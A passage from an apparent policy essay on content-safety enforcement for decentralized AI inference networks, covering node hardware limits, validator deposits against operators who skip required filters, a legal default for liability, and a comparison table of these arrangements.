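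The hardware requirements also suggest that these nodes don't check content. 0G requires 64 megabytes of memory and one processor core. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 4 gigabytes even when compressed, roughly 60 times as much. A node that met only the minimum could confirm that another machine was online, but it couldn't run a filter like Llama Guard 3 on that machine's output.

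People buy licences for these nodes and can pay a company to run them. 0G set aside 15% of its total token supply for licence holders, and it reduces their rewards when a node is offline or breaks the rules. The monitoring that these rewards pay for doesn't yet appear to include content.

AI Power Grid's *Validator Node* describes a narrower plan, which the network lists as "coming soon". Validators would deposit at least 10,000 of the network's coins, recheck a sample of jobs, and risk losing the deposit if they reported falsely. They would check whether a worker ran the model it claimed to run, but not whether the answer was safe.

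A network could extend such a scheme to filters, and deposits can work even when checks are rare. This addresses the usual objection, which Delphi Digital calls the verifier's dilemma: nobody checks if checking costs more than catching a cheat is worth. Suppose an operator gains a hundredth of a cent per request by skipping the required filter, and monitors recheck one request in 1,000 with the same filter. The filter flags about 1.1% of requests, so the monitors would catch the operator about once every 92,000 requests. The operator would have gained about $9 by then, so losing a $10 deposit would make skipping the filter unprofitable on average.

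This works only if the rule punishes operators for not running the agreed filter. A rule against harmful answers would be much harder to enforce, because someone would have to judge each answer. An honest operator could also lose its deposit when the filter missed something.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because monitors have to read the prompts they recheck. On a confidential network, attestation can replace this rechecking without showing the prompts to anyone. A $10 deposit also won't compensate a victim, so monitoring needs to be combined with another source of compensation.

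### The law names one party who answers by default

A law could require one party to compensate an injured person whenever a required check is missing or fails, even if somebody else caused the failure. That party could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. EU product liability law already gives injured people a list of businesses to pursue when a manufacturer is abroad. For AI networks, the most sensible party to hold liable is whoever gave the user access, which would usually be the application developer, or the gateway if the user connects to it directly.

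The victim would then need to find only one party instead of tracing a request through several countries. The named party would also have good reason to organize the other checks, since choosing operators with signed policies, asking for deposits and keeping attestation records would help it recover its losses.

Suppose a court orders a gateway to pay $50,000 to someone whose picture a user turned into a fake nude. The gateway's records show that an operator had bypassed the filter it promised to run. The law lets the gateway recover the full amount from that operator, but if the operator is anonymous and left a $1,000 deposit, the gateway will probably get only the deposit. After one case like that, the gateway would demand larger deposits, buy insurance or stop using anonymous operators.

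The main objection is that nobody would want to be the named party. A participant in *Boundary Nodes as Censors* couldn't imagine a gateway operator agreeing to let the community sue it for failing to act. Companies might leave the market, block too much or insist on reading every prompt, and the remaining gateways might be too poor or too hard to find for a lawsuit to matter. A law could reduce these risks by covering only a few serious harms and limiting what a party owes if it can prove it ran an approved filter. Attestation could supply that proof without anyone reading the prompts.

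Compensation also requires a victim who knows about the harm. It would do little about weapons instructions that nobody has used yet, so a regulator would also need to inspect filters and impose fines. According to Flores, at least five US jurisdictions have written rules against certain AI outputs but leave each provider to check its own compliance.

### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are rough judgements. Coverage is the share of harmful requests the arrangement could stop. Resistance to capture is how hard it would be for a government, company or group of voters to take over the check and use it for their own purposes.

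| Arrangement | Coverage | Privacy | Cost | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral infrastructure | Low, since users can switch applications | High if the filter runs on the user's device | Low for the network | High |
| Gateway filter | High if every gateway must filter | Low, since the gateway reads prompts | Low | Low if there are few gateways |
| Filter inside the protected code | High, if the filter is good | High | High | Medium, since changes are public but a few people control the list |
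| Signed policies | Low without a minimum policy, medium with one | Low, since operators read prompts | Medium | High |
| Shared blocklists | Low to medium, since they stop only known offenders and models | High for lists of models, low for lists of accounts | Low in money, high in volunteers' time | Medium, or low if the sources are secret |
| Monitors and deposits | Medium | Low, since monitors read prompts too | Medium to high | Medium, or low if a few companies run most monitors |
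| Legal default | Medium, since it works only on parties that courts can reach | Medium, since the named party may want to read prompts | High for the named party | Medium, since governments write the rules but courts can review them |
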